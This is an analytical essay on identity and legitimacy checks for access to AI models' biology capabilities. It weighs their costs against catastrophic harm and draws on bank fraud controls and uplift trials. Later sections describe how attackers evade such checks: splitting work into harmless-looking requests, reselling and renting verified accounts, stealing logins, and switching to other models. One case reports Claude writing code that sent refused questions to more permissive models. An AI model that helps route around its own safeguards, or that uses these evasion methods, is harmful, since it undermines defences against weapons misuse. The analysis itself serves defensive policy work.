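The developers seem to separate two jobs that a bank combines. Their classifiers decide within seconds what happens to a request, and their reviewers decide over days who deserves more trust. This separation is probably unavoidable for the riskiest biology, because a person has to read something to check legitimacy. The separation is harder to explain for borderline requests, where a document check that takes minutes could provide some useful evidence and deter some people from continuing.

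### What the companies have published about results

The developers have not published the figures needed to judge whether any of these programmes works. They have not reported how many applicants they refuse, how many approved users they later remove, or how many flagged users go on to verify and turn out to be legitimate.

Most of the available numbers describe programme size. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, an earlier cybersecurity programme whose members are moving to Specialized Access, by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. OpenAI says in its application form for businesses that its measures cannot prevent all misuse but greatly reduce the risk when combined with its other cyber safeguards, though it does not estimate by how much.

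Anthropic has described blocking scientists whose work raised concerns about biological weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that they had hidden their location and purpose. These cases are evidence that monitoring can find some users who avoid the checks, but they are little help in judging how well Anthropic vets the users who apply.

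Outsiders also have trouble judging how much harm the programmes need to prevent. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic let outside evaluators test a near-final version of the model for other dangers but disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks. The critique recommends one because Anthropic's own assessment rests largely on subjective evidence. Without a good estimate of the danger, outsiders could not tell whether the checks are too strict or too lax, even if they had accurate figures on refusals.

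Removal figures alone would also be ambiguous. If a developer approved 10,000 users and removed 20, it might have very few malicious users or might be missing most of them. Testing the checks directly would be more informative. The developer could hire testers to apply with invented employers, borrowed credentials or implausible projects, and have others gradually depart from their stated purpose after approval. It could then publish the share that its reviewers and monitors caught, without revealing which methods evaded them. NIST plans to test DNA suppliers with simulated attacks, and a similar exercise would not be much harder for an AI access programme.

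## Whether the payments calculation holds for rare, catastrophic harm

Without published results from the access programmes, a developer has to estimate whether an identity check would be worthwhile. Banks do this by comparing the expected costs of allowing, challenging and declining a payment. A developer can make the same comparison for an AI model, but the answer depends on an input that is almost unknown.

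### A worked example for an AI service

Every number in this example is an assumption. An AI service has 100 million users, 10 of whom want help with a biological attack. A detector flags 90% of the malicious users and 0.5% of the rest. The developer asks every flagged user to verify their identity, and this stops 80% of the malicious users who face the check, because they fail it or give up.

The detector flags about 500,000 legitimate users and nine of the ten attackers. The check stops 7.2 of those nine on average, so about three attackers keep access, one because the detector missed them and about two because they passed the check.

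The flag is a strong signal, 180 times as common among malicious users as among legitimate ones. But only one user in 10 million is malicious, so even in the flagged group the share is only about one in 56,000.

Suppose each check costs $5, including the user's time and any work the user abandons, and each attacker who gets help causes $1 million of expected harm. A check pays for itself if

probability of misuse > cost of check ÷ (share of attackers stopped × expected harm) = 5 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000,000), or about 6 in a million

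The flagged group's rate of 18 in a million is above the threshold, and the checks cost $2.5 million and prevent $7.2 million of expected harm. But if the expected harm per attacker is $10,000, the threshold rises to about 600 in a million. The checks then cost more than the harm they prevent, because they avert only $72,000 of expected harm at the same cost.

The break-even point is about $350,000 per attacker. There are further thresholds above it, because a developer can also refuse flagged users outright. If each refusal costs a legitimate user $100, the cheapest policies are:

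| Expected harm per attacker served | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below $350,000 | Let flagged users continue without a check |
| $350,000 to $26 million | Check flagged users |
| $26 million to $620 million | Refuse flagged users |
| Above $620 million | Refuse flagged users and check everyone else |

### The number nobody has measured

The expected harm per attacker is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by how much the model's help raises the chance of success. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used Covid-19 as a guide to the scale of the loss, citing estimates of $13.8 trillion in lost output and 7 to 13 million excess deaths.

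If we count only the lost output, an expected harm of $1 million means the model adds a 1 in 14 million chance of the attacker causing a pandemic on that scale, and an expected harm of $10,000 means it adds a 1 in 1.4 billion chance. The developer should ignore the flag if the added chance is below 1 in 40 million and refuse the user if it is above 1 in 520,000. No experiment could distinguish between probabilities this small.

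The number of attackers is also a guess. With one attacker among the 100 million users instead of ten, attackers would make up 1.8 in a million of the flagged users, and the break-even harm would rise to $3.5 million.

### What the uplift trials found

Researchers have measured how much models help people with parts of the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which took place in 2025 and whose transcripts Rodriguez and colleagues later reviewed. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models with their safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks modelled on the production of a virus, and nobody told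 them which methods or materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without completed the core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have more than doubled success or cut it by three quarters. People with models did get further, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, but the interval was again wide (0.74 to 2.62).

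Rodriguez and colleagues looked at the task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. According to the original records, 56 people in the model group had requested the right pieces and only 12 finished the task, so most seemed to have lacked the manual skill. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%.

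Some biologists doubt that inexperience offers much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. A new trial with current models would be better evidence than this expert judgement.

Models have helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not making full use of them.

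The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests, based on the two trials, that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Automation could narrow that gap. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks combining biology and software. Leading models matched or exceeded experts, and an older OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot.

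An attacker also has to plan the attack. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for plans written with only the internet, but every participant made critical errors. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared novices using the company's new model with novices using an existing one, Kimi K3. This comparison is more useful to a developer because an attacker can already use the existing model. However, the trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result and included no laboratory work.

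For its strongest models, Anthropic relies heavily on expert opinion. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert scored it at the level of a world-leading specialist. In a benign exercise on crop disease, graders could not reliably tell the plans of specialist teams from those of generalist teams, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

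Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but cannot replace the scarce experts needed for new ones. It reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. It had earlier judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

OpenAI's newest tests are further removed from an attack. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two of them. In one, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, a model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The other simulates laboratory work with harmless organisms.

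Each of these studies measures success at a task or the quality of a plan, so none gives the input the formula needs. Even with a precise uplift ratio, calculating the added harm would still require the attacker's chance of success without help. Suppose an attacker working alone has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a Covid-scale pandemic. A model that quadruples that chance adds about $41,000 of expected harm, far below the break-even point. If the attacker's chance without help is instead one in a million, a model that raises it by only 40% adds $5.5 million. Which policy is cheapest therefore depends more on this starting chance than on the uplift researchers can measure.

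Experts do tend to agree that the risk is rising. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts. About 70% believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. But a meaningful increase could fall anywhere in the table of policies above.

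### What banks have that AI developers lack

A bank can start with poor estimates because it can soon correct them using fraud reports. If only 18 in a million of a developer's flagged users are malicious, the developer would have to investigate about 56,000 of them to expect one attacker among them, and it might not recognise him.

Frequent losses also make an average useful. A bank that expects to lose €10 million to fraud this year will probably lose about that much. In the AI example, the $7.2 million of prevented harm comes from a very small chance of preventing a loss of trillions. In almost every year, the developer would spend $2.5 million on checks and see no benefit. A manager who judged the checks by experience would probably cancel them, even if they were worth having.

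The bank also knows the most it can lose on a payment before approving it, and can refund the victim afterwards. A pandemic has no comparable limit, and money cannot compensate people who have died. The $13.8 trillion used here leaves out those deaths and the possibility of a pandemic worse than Covid-19.

Most victims of a pandemic would have no relationship with the developer. No rule like the liability shift in card payments covers an AI developer that skips an identity check, so victims would have to sue under general law and prove that the model's help caused the attack, perhaps without access to the attacker's conversations with it.

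Even a successful lawsuit could not recover more than the developer owns. A company worth $1 trillion could pay about 7% of a $13.8 trillion loss. If the expected harm to society is $1 million per attacker, the developer's share is at most about $72,000. A developer that counted only its own losses would not run the checks, even though they would be worthwhile for society.

Anthropic (2026) proposed in a June policy framework that compliance with a federal safety regime should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law. Victims could then still sue, but a developer could not pay for a loss greater than the company's worth. Reputation and employees' concern for safety also give developers reasons to run checks, and the existing programmes show that these motives have some effect.

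### How little zero incidents prove

A developer that has never found a biological attacker among its users may conclude that there are hardly any. The rule of three, a standard statistical shortcut, shows how weak that evidence is. If each of n users independently has a probability p of being malicious, the chance that none of them is malicious is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

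p = 3 ÷ n

So zero cases among n users rules out only rates above 3 in n, with 95% confidence.

Anthropic's biological classifiers were accidentally off on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people, mostly contractors, had access during that time. Anthropic later searched the conversations with a Claude model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

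By the rule of three, zero cases among 50,000 people is consistent with a rate of up to 60 in a million. That upper limit is 600 times the base rate assumed in the worked example and more than three times the rate in the example's flagged group. To rule out a rate above one in 10 million, a developer would need to observe 30 million users without a case.

The limit should be calculated from the number of people, because exchanges by the same person are not independent. Using the 133 million exchanges instead would wrongly give a limit of one in 44 million. The rule also assumes that the search would have detected every case. If it would have detected only half, the limit doubles to 120 in a million. Contractors hired to rate a model's answers may also differ from the public, in either direction.

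The same reasoning applies to time. If three years pass without an AI-assisted biological attack, the rule of three excludes only average rates above one attack a year.

### Substitutes for fraud reports

Developers can create some of the missing labels by paying people to attack their systems. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful questions, and has averaged more than 100 active testers a month. Each attempt has a known label because the tester is trying to break the safeguard. Measurements from such tests can replace the assumed 90% and 80% in the worked example.

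Bounties can't measure the number of real attackers or the harm each would cause. They also cover only the part of the system that testers face. In one programme, testers try to get answers to eight harmful questions past a classifier, so the results don't show whether someone with a borrowed identity could pass an identity check. Real attackers may also have more time, or less skill, than people who compete for a bounty.

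Near misses are another source of data. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. One near miss can also lead investigators to others. After a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on virus research, investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

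A developer can learn from such cases how people disguise their work, but it can't easily turn them into a probability. Anthropic did not determine that anyone intended harm, so it is uncertain whether each case was an attempt to cause it. The count also depends on how hard the company looks. In February, Anthropic had given less priority to reviewing conversations after the fact because the results were not actionable enough. If a developer doubled its investigators and found twice as many near misses, the risk might not have changed. A developer that counted only blocked requests would have missed two of the five published cases, both involving toxins. The classifier let most of the work in those cases through because Anthropic had not designed it to restrict work of that kind.

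Deterrence also makes the calculation less reliable. Suppose eight of the ten attackers in the worked example stay away because they know the service checks identities. The check has become far more valuable, but the share of attackers in the flagged group has fallen from 18 to 3.6 in a million. That is below the threshold of about 6 in a million, so a developer applying the formula would remove the check. Banks face this problem too, but a bank that drops a challenge too early will see fraud rise within months and can restore it.

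### Layers that fail together

Developers often answer doubts about one safeguard by pointing to the others. An identity check does not have to stop every attacker if a classifier, account monitoring and DNA suppliers' screening can stop some of those who get past it. If three safeguards each stop 80% of attackers and fail independently, only 0.8% get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Independence between safeguards is a strong assumption. Suppose that each of three safeguards stops 80% of attackers overall, but 5% of attackers have an advantage that defeats all three, such as a job at an approved institution. Then about 5.4% of attackers get through, nearly seven times the 0.8% that would if the safeguards were independent. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 5.1%, because almost all the remaining attackers have that advantage.

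The gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms was a failure of this kind. The Next Web explains that a setting meant for internal use turned off the blocking and the logging, so anyone reviewing the conversations later would have had to return to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. An attacker hired by such a vendor would have got past the identity check, the classifier and the later review together. Anthropic concluded that it was more likely than it had thought to have other unknown gaps, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

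Trusted access programmes deliberately link vetting to classifiers by applying weaker classifiers to approved users. Anthropic argues from its five cases that a classifier alone cannot both permit beneficial research and prevent harm, because it cannot reliably identify intent. It also argues that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. But an attacker who gets through the vetting defeats two safeguards with one deception. In February, one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 people from Anthropic's classifiers. By then, Anthropic had begun to grant exemptions to individual employees who needed them instead of to whole organisations, which limits how many people can exploit a single vetting decision.

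Other safeguards also reduce the measured value of each new one. If they would stop 90% of the attackers whom the identity check misses, the expected harm per attacker served in the worked example falls from $1 million to $100,000, and the check costs more than it saves. The same argument could justify removing each safeguard in turn because the others remain. A developer should therefore compare whole combinations of safeguards, including what happens when one fails unnoticed.

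### Setting a ceiling on misses

A developer could stop trying to minimise expected loss and instead set a limit on the share of attackers it is willing to serve. In the worked example it serves 28%. A ceiling of 5% would be impossible with the same detector, since it misses 10% of attackers before any check begins. The developer would need a more sensitive detector and a stricter check, perhaps with these assumed results:

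| | Original design | 5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers flagged | 90% | 98% |
| Flagged attackers stopped | 80% | 97% |
| Attackers served, out of 10 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate users flagged | 500,000 | 5 million |
| Cost per check | $5 | $50 |
| Total cost | $2.5 million | $250 million |

The stricter design stops 2.3 more attackers for an extra $247.5 million, or about $107 million each, and a developer that chooses this ceiling accepts that price. If a pandemic costs $13.8 trillion, the extra spending is justified only if the model would raise each of those attackers' chance of causing one by at least 1 in 130,000. The choice of ceiling still depends on this unknown probability, but the developer no longer needs to know it to run the system.

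A practical advantage of a ceiling on the miss rate is that testers can check it. By the rule of three, if testers make 60 independent attempts and the safeguards stop all of them, the miss rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 5%. Checking a ceiling of 1% would take 300 attempts, all of them stopped. The developer would have to repeat the tests when attackers change their methods, and real attackers may still do better than the testers.

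Capability thresholds are another alternative, and Anthropic already uses them. Its policy is to apply stronger protections once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. To do this, Anthropic does not need to estimate how many of its users are malicious. When it can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, it assumes the model has. It did this with Claude Opus 4, whose 2.53-fold uplift in the planning trial was below the company's mark of 2.8.

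This rule determines when to add safeguards but not how strict to make them, so it still needs something like a limit on misses. It also applies to every user at once. At Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic's uncertainty about attackers led to safeguards that also burdened people asking about blood tests.

A fixed ceiling on the miss rate seems a better basis for identity checks than an estimate of expected harm, because only the miss rate can currently be measured, using red-team tests. But a developer has a reason to set the ceiling too high, since it pays for the checks and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. A regulator could set the ceiling instead, as European law does for banks' fraud rates. AI developers would then have to use independent tests to prove they comply, and much of the burden would fall on legitimate users, who would be checked more often.

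## How attackers pass or avoid the checks

A developer that sets a limit on misses has to know how attackers get through. Each step of a check can fail, and each failure has a counterpart in payments:

| What goes wrong | In card payments | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The signal never fires | A thief keeps every purchase small and ordinary | A user spreads a harmful project over many innocuous requests |
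| The wrong person passes | A fraudster uses a forged document or rents somebody's account | A user buys an account that a stranger has verified |
| A verified account changes hands | A thief steals a customer's login | A thief steals a researcher's login |
| The right person misuses real access | A customer lets criminals move money through her account | A scientist uses approved access for harmful work |
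| The attacker goes elsewhere | A fraudster moves to a bank with weaker controls | A user switches to another company's model or downloads one |

### Harmful work in harmless pieces

A check triggered by a single request happens only if that request looks suspicious. An attacker who needs help with a long project can often avoid the check by splitting the work into requests that each look like ordinary research.

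Suppose a harmful project has five parts. In their normal work, 2% of legitimate biology users ask about any given part, and one in 10,000 asks about all five, since people who ask about one topic often ask about related ones. Malicious users ask about all five because they need them all. Asking about a given part is then 50 times as common among malicious users as among legitimate ones, while asking about all five is 10,000 times as common. If one biology user in a million is malicious, about one in 20,000 of the users who ask about a given part is malicious, compared with about one in 100 of those who ask about all five.

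If an attacker splits a dangerous request into parts, a developer that can act only on single requests must either challenge everyone who asks about any part, which could be up to a tenth of its biology users, or let every part through. A developer that looks at the whole account can wait until a user has asked about the combination of parts, and challenge only one legitimate user in 10,000. But by then the user has most of the answers.

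Anthropic's September 2026 threat report contains several examples from outside biology. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator building phishing pages and spyware. The safeguards worked less consistently when the operator broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions. A group in northern Yemen split up its work on rocket guidance software in the same way, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. A Russian procurement manager buying military goods asked for price enquiries and tender documents, each of which looked mundane.

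Account-level analysis stores a user's history and looks for combinations of requests. A user can defeat it by asking about each part of a task from a different account, so the developer also has to work out which accounts belong together. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against an attacker who has many of them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

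Resellers make it much harder to check who is using a model. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a large Chinese market for access to Claude, in which middlemen use their own accounts to forward customers' requests. The trade is fairly open. According to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of one Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants resold access.

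The developer can't see who a reseller's customers are. One account may carry questions from dozens of customers, and a single customer's questions may be split across several accounts, which hides any combination of questions from the same person. Qian adds that a reseller can replace a banned account within hours.

The best available response to resold accounts is to look for signs of resale, since an account shared by a dozen people rarely behaves like an account with one user. When Anthropic detects these signs, it can require an identity check and ban accounts that fail it. This does not stop a patient attacker who opens one ordinary account with each of several companies, so that no company sees more than a part or two of the project.

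### Forged, synthetic and borrowed identities

An attacker who triggers an identity check may pass it under another name. The best evidence on how often people try this comes from finance. *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), from Cifas, a British nonprofit whose members share fraud data, reports more than 242,000 cases of identity fraud in 2025. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports nearly 130,000 in the first half of 2026, 9% more than a year earlier. Both figures include only cases that members noticed and recorded, and better reporting explains some of the recent growth.

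Forgers increasingly use AI, but most still don't. Entrust's *Identity Fraud Report* attributes one in five fraudulent attempts at biometric checks to deepfakes, and found that deepfake selfies rose by 58% in 2025. Persona, which checks documents for both OpenAI and Anthropic, analysed more than 27 million selfies it had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, and found that 76.5% of attempts used no AI-generated image (Antipov, 2026, *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*). Both companies sell identity checks and can count only the fakes they caught. If AI-generated fakes are harder to catch, their true share is higher.

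A synthetic identity mixes real and invented details to create a person who doesn't exist. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* puts US losses on unsecured credit at $2.94 billion in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2020. The estimate comes from Datos Insights and Mitek, another seller of identity checks. Financial institutions surveyed by Federal Reserve Financial Services (2026) reported seeing more accounts opened with synthetic identities.

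Other criminals use a money mule, a real person who lets them move money through her own account, usually for a fee. Cifas members recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, a rise of 69%, and 57% of them involved people under 30. The increase may partly reflect Cifas's new reporting category for mules. The Federal Reserve survey found that institutions often learned about a mule account only after the money had gone.

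Evidence on forged documents and selfies applies almost directly to AI accounts, because AI developers buy the same checks from the same companies. Synthetic identities matter less, because the credit record a fraudster builds to get a loan for an invented borrower doesn't help him pass a document check and a live selfie. He would still need a forged document. Synthetic identities are mainly a danger where the developer asks only for a phone number or a payment card.

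Renting another person's identity is the method that carries over best to AI services, and a market for it already exists. Antipov (2026) reports in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* that middlemen in Russia charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get a customer through Claude's identity check. They recruit migrant workers, some on building sites, from Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, where Anthropic offers its service. The worker shows a genuine passport and takes a share of the fee. In China, sellers have advertised accounts in the names of Indonesians for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $350), depending on the subscription. A viral story that a trader recruited villagers in Sumatra is unconfirmed, and nobody has published the number of buyers in either country.

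A forgery detector is useless here because the document and the live face that matches it are both real. The price is also far too low to deter someone planning a biological attack, so a developer should not assume that a document check alone will stop most determined attackers.

Buying access through a reseller exposes an attacker to other risks. Qian explains that a reseller can store every question and answer that passes through its server, and that some Chinese developers warn of blackmail. The attacker also may not get the model he paid for. Researchers who audited 17 resellers found that substituting other models was widespread. What the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, while the official version scored 84%.

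A developer can counter rented identities by repeating the face check at a time the user can't predict, and always before unlocking anything sensitive. By then, the person who lent the identity will probably be unavailable. Persona launched a tool in September 2026 that re-examines suspicious checks after users have passed them, though it is not known whether Anthropic uses it. For advanced biology, requiring an institutional reference is a better barrier, since few people who rent out their passports can also get a reference from a laboratory. An attacker could still pass the repeated face check if the lender stays available, or meet the reference requirement if the lender works in the right laboratory.

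### Verified accounts in other hands

Stealing an account that has already passed the check may be easier than passing it. In Britain, account takeovers rose by 6% in 2025 to more than 78,000, while identity fraud fell by 3%. Cifas interpreted the fall as criminals switching from opening accounts to hijacking them. If that is right, an AI developer that introduces a passport check should expect more attempts to steal accounts that have passed it. But identity fraud rose again in early 2026, so the shift was either temporary or smaller than it looked.

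Codes sent by text message offer weak protection. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets a phone company to transfer the victim's number to a SIM card he controls, and then receives the victim's codes. Cifas reports that unauthorised swaps in the first half of 2026 were up 402% on a year earlier.

Anthropic describes a group of data thieves who stole API keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to access an AI model and attack other organisations. The seven-day expiry that Anthropic now imposes on some keys in its cybersecurity programme would have limited that use to a week. Hardware security keys prevent most logins with stolen passwords.

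The checks do less about logins that people hand over willingly. In a Cifas survey, 13% of employees said that in the past year they had sold their company login to a former colleague or knew someone who had. The survey's headline calls all of them sellers, but some may only know a seller, and several people can know the same one. Even a small share of sellers would matter for a programme that gives thousands of scientists access to restricted biology.

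Someone who lends a login can lend the hardware key with it. The developer can then only watch for changes in the account's questions, working hours or devices, and ask for a live selfie before letting the session continue. A borrower who works in the same laboratory on the same subject would probably not change any of these enough to set off the check.

### Five scientists and Claude

The best public evidence on misuse by genuine experts is Anthropic's account of five cases in biology. Users evaded the company's regional restrictions in all five.

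| Research | What Claude did | How the biology classifier responded |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya virus, in work planned for a military research institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked requests for help with the grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing for several weeks | Kept the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models |
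| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application | Allowed it, because the plan focused on weakening a virus |
| An atlas of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Helped to develop both | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigning toxins by computer for a national programme | Helped with the research and co-wrote progress reports | Allowed most of it |

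The chikungunya work is the only case whose detection Anthropic explains in any detail. In May 2026 the classifier blocked the grant application, which was for gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger properties). The combination of its content and the military institute worried staff, who investigated and found the platform that resold access to life scientists. The orthopoxvirus account also belonged to a reseller, and Anthropic traced its logins to infrastructure shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. Anthropic does not explain what first drew its attention to the other three users.

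Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. In the chikungunya case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the traffic, and shared its findings with the affected AI developers and with governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The platform then began sending biology questions to more permissive models. Its developer wrote a test that failed if Claude received a question it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

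The purpose of the research is still uncertain. Anthropic did not allege any intent to harm, and it withheld the scientists' names and countries. In the New York Times, Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* used stronger language, referring to "several potential plots". Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who considers it a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. The pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases.

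Koblentz thinks the evasion could be a sign of secrecy or just of scientists wanting to use the best tools. To tell which, he would look at the researchers' publications, funding and institutions, and at other evidence about the country. An AI developer's own records contain little of this.

#### Would an identity check have stopped them?

The biology classifier would have triggered a check in only one of the five cases, the chikungunya application. The bird flu researcher stayed on weaker models with looser safeguards. The classifier allowed the orthopoxvirus application and most of the toxin work, so it would not have prompted the developer to ask for proof.

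Signals of a hidden location or a resold account could have triggered a check in all five cases. Having to show a passport might have ended access for the three apparently individual users, or forced them to borrow someone else's passport. It would have done much less to stop the two resellers' customers, because the reseller or someone the reseller had hired would have appeared on camera, and the scientists using the accounts would never have seen the check. The chikungunya operator quickly returned under new identities, which suggests that any interruption might have been brief.

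However, if the same scientists had lived in countries where Anthropic offers its service, they would probably have passed an identity check, and perhaps a legitimacy check, because they appear to have had real institutions and fundable projects. So if a check had stopped them, the reason would probably have been where they lived. To stop the research because of its content, a reviewer would have had to read the plan and decide that it was too dangerous for anyone to pursue with the model's help.

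In the bird flu case, restricting the strongest models limited the uplift without establishing who the researcher was or what he wanted. He exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but on models that Anthropic judged could offer mainly clerical help.

### When approval adds to the risk

None of the five cases involved someone Anthropic had vetted and approved for biology, so they don't show how often approved users misuse their access. In British finance, Cifas members recorded more than 106,000 cases of misuse by the genuine account holder in 2025, up 43%. Most of these account holders had presumably passed their identity checks honestly. Misuse should be far rarer among vetted biologists, but each case could do much more damage.

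One objection to verification as a whole is that when a developer offers stronger capabilities to people who pass a check, any attacker who passes gets them too.

Suppose ten attackers use a public model whose safeguards limit each of them to one unit of expected harm, and unrestricted access to the model's biology capabilities would raise that to 20 units each. If the developer offers this access to verified users and one of the ten attackers gets through the check, total expected harm almost triples, from 10 units to 29, even though the check stopped the other nine. To keep the increase below 10%, the developer could let through no more than about one attacker in 190.

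The objection is correct if the alternative is to keep the capabilities closed to everyone. A verification programme can then only add risk, which the benefit to legitimate researchers has to justify. But the programme looks very good compared with opening the capabilities to everyone, which would raise expected harm to 200 units. Critics and supporters of verification may agree about how well a check works and disagree only about which alternative to compare it with.

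Developers can reduce the harm from a wrong approval by narrowing what each approval covers. A researcher who studies antibodies doesn't need help with modifying viruses, so limiting her access to her declared project leaves an impostor or a corrupt insider with far fewer capabilities to misuse. Developers can then monitor for use that departs from the declared purpose and alert someone else at the institution. For the most sensitive tasks, they could require a second approved person to confirm each request, so that one insider could not act alone.

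An insider whose approved project already covers the dangerous work would pass almost all of these checks. His questions match his stated purpose, his employer vouches for him, and a colleague may confirm the request in good faith. The remaining option is to withhold a small set of capabilities even from approved scientists, which also blocks the honest ones.

### Moving to another model

When Claude refused, the chikungunya platform sent questions to other models. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not identify the competing model or reveal whether it answered. The Chinese company Zhipu also switched models after Anthropic's safeguards hampered its attempt to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills. Zhipu's employees turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

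Even if every closed model had equally strict checks, an attacker could download an open-weight model and run it on his own computer, where the developer cannot monitor him. A check on a closed model therefore restricts access only to capabilities that open models do not yet have.

There is little public evidence on how far open models trail leading models in biology. In the earlier test on preparing clinical samples, an expert preferred two open models' answers to Claude Opus 5's, which suggests that the gap is small on at least some ordinary laboratory questions. The test does not show how large the gap is on the long, difficult projects for which an attacker would most want a leading model, and it cannot be used to estimate the gap in months.

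The gap between closed and open models limits how long a check can protect a capability. If open models take nine months to match a closed one, the check protects that capability for at most nine months. The developer's next model may bring new capabilities worth protecting, but an attacker willing to wait will eventually get the old ones without any check.

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, may shorten the gap. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a distillation campaign that it attributes to Alibaba, which has released many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Anthropic also found that distillation from a leading model could help another model gain dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology, and that the original model's safeguards did not transfer.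 Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and it published no figures for the biological effect, so the size of that effect is unclear.

The distillation campaigns also link displacement to identity checks, because the fake accounts that serve ordinary customers in restricted countries can supply training data for a rival model. A developer that shuts down those accounts may slow the spread of its capabilities to models that nobody can monitor, even if it never finds a biological attacker among the users.

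#### Sharing information about removed users

Banks also push fraud onto one another when they tighten their controls, but they have built ways to track it. Cifas has nearly 800 members in banking, retail, insurance, telecoms and other sectors, who can warn one another by recording frauds. Cifas estimates that it helped businesses prevent more than £2.4 billion in losses in 2025. It also reports that fraud shifted that year towards taking over accounts for mobile phone products, but because its members include telecoms companies, they could see where the criminals had gone.

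AI developers share information too, mostly about particular investigations. Anthropic gave its chikungunya findings to the affected AI companies and, in other cases, shared technical indicators with partners. This falls well short of a database that every developer checks before approving an account, roughly what Feldman and colleagues proposed for biological tools. The sharing is also voluntary. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding the cases and making them public, but noted that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks.

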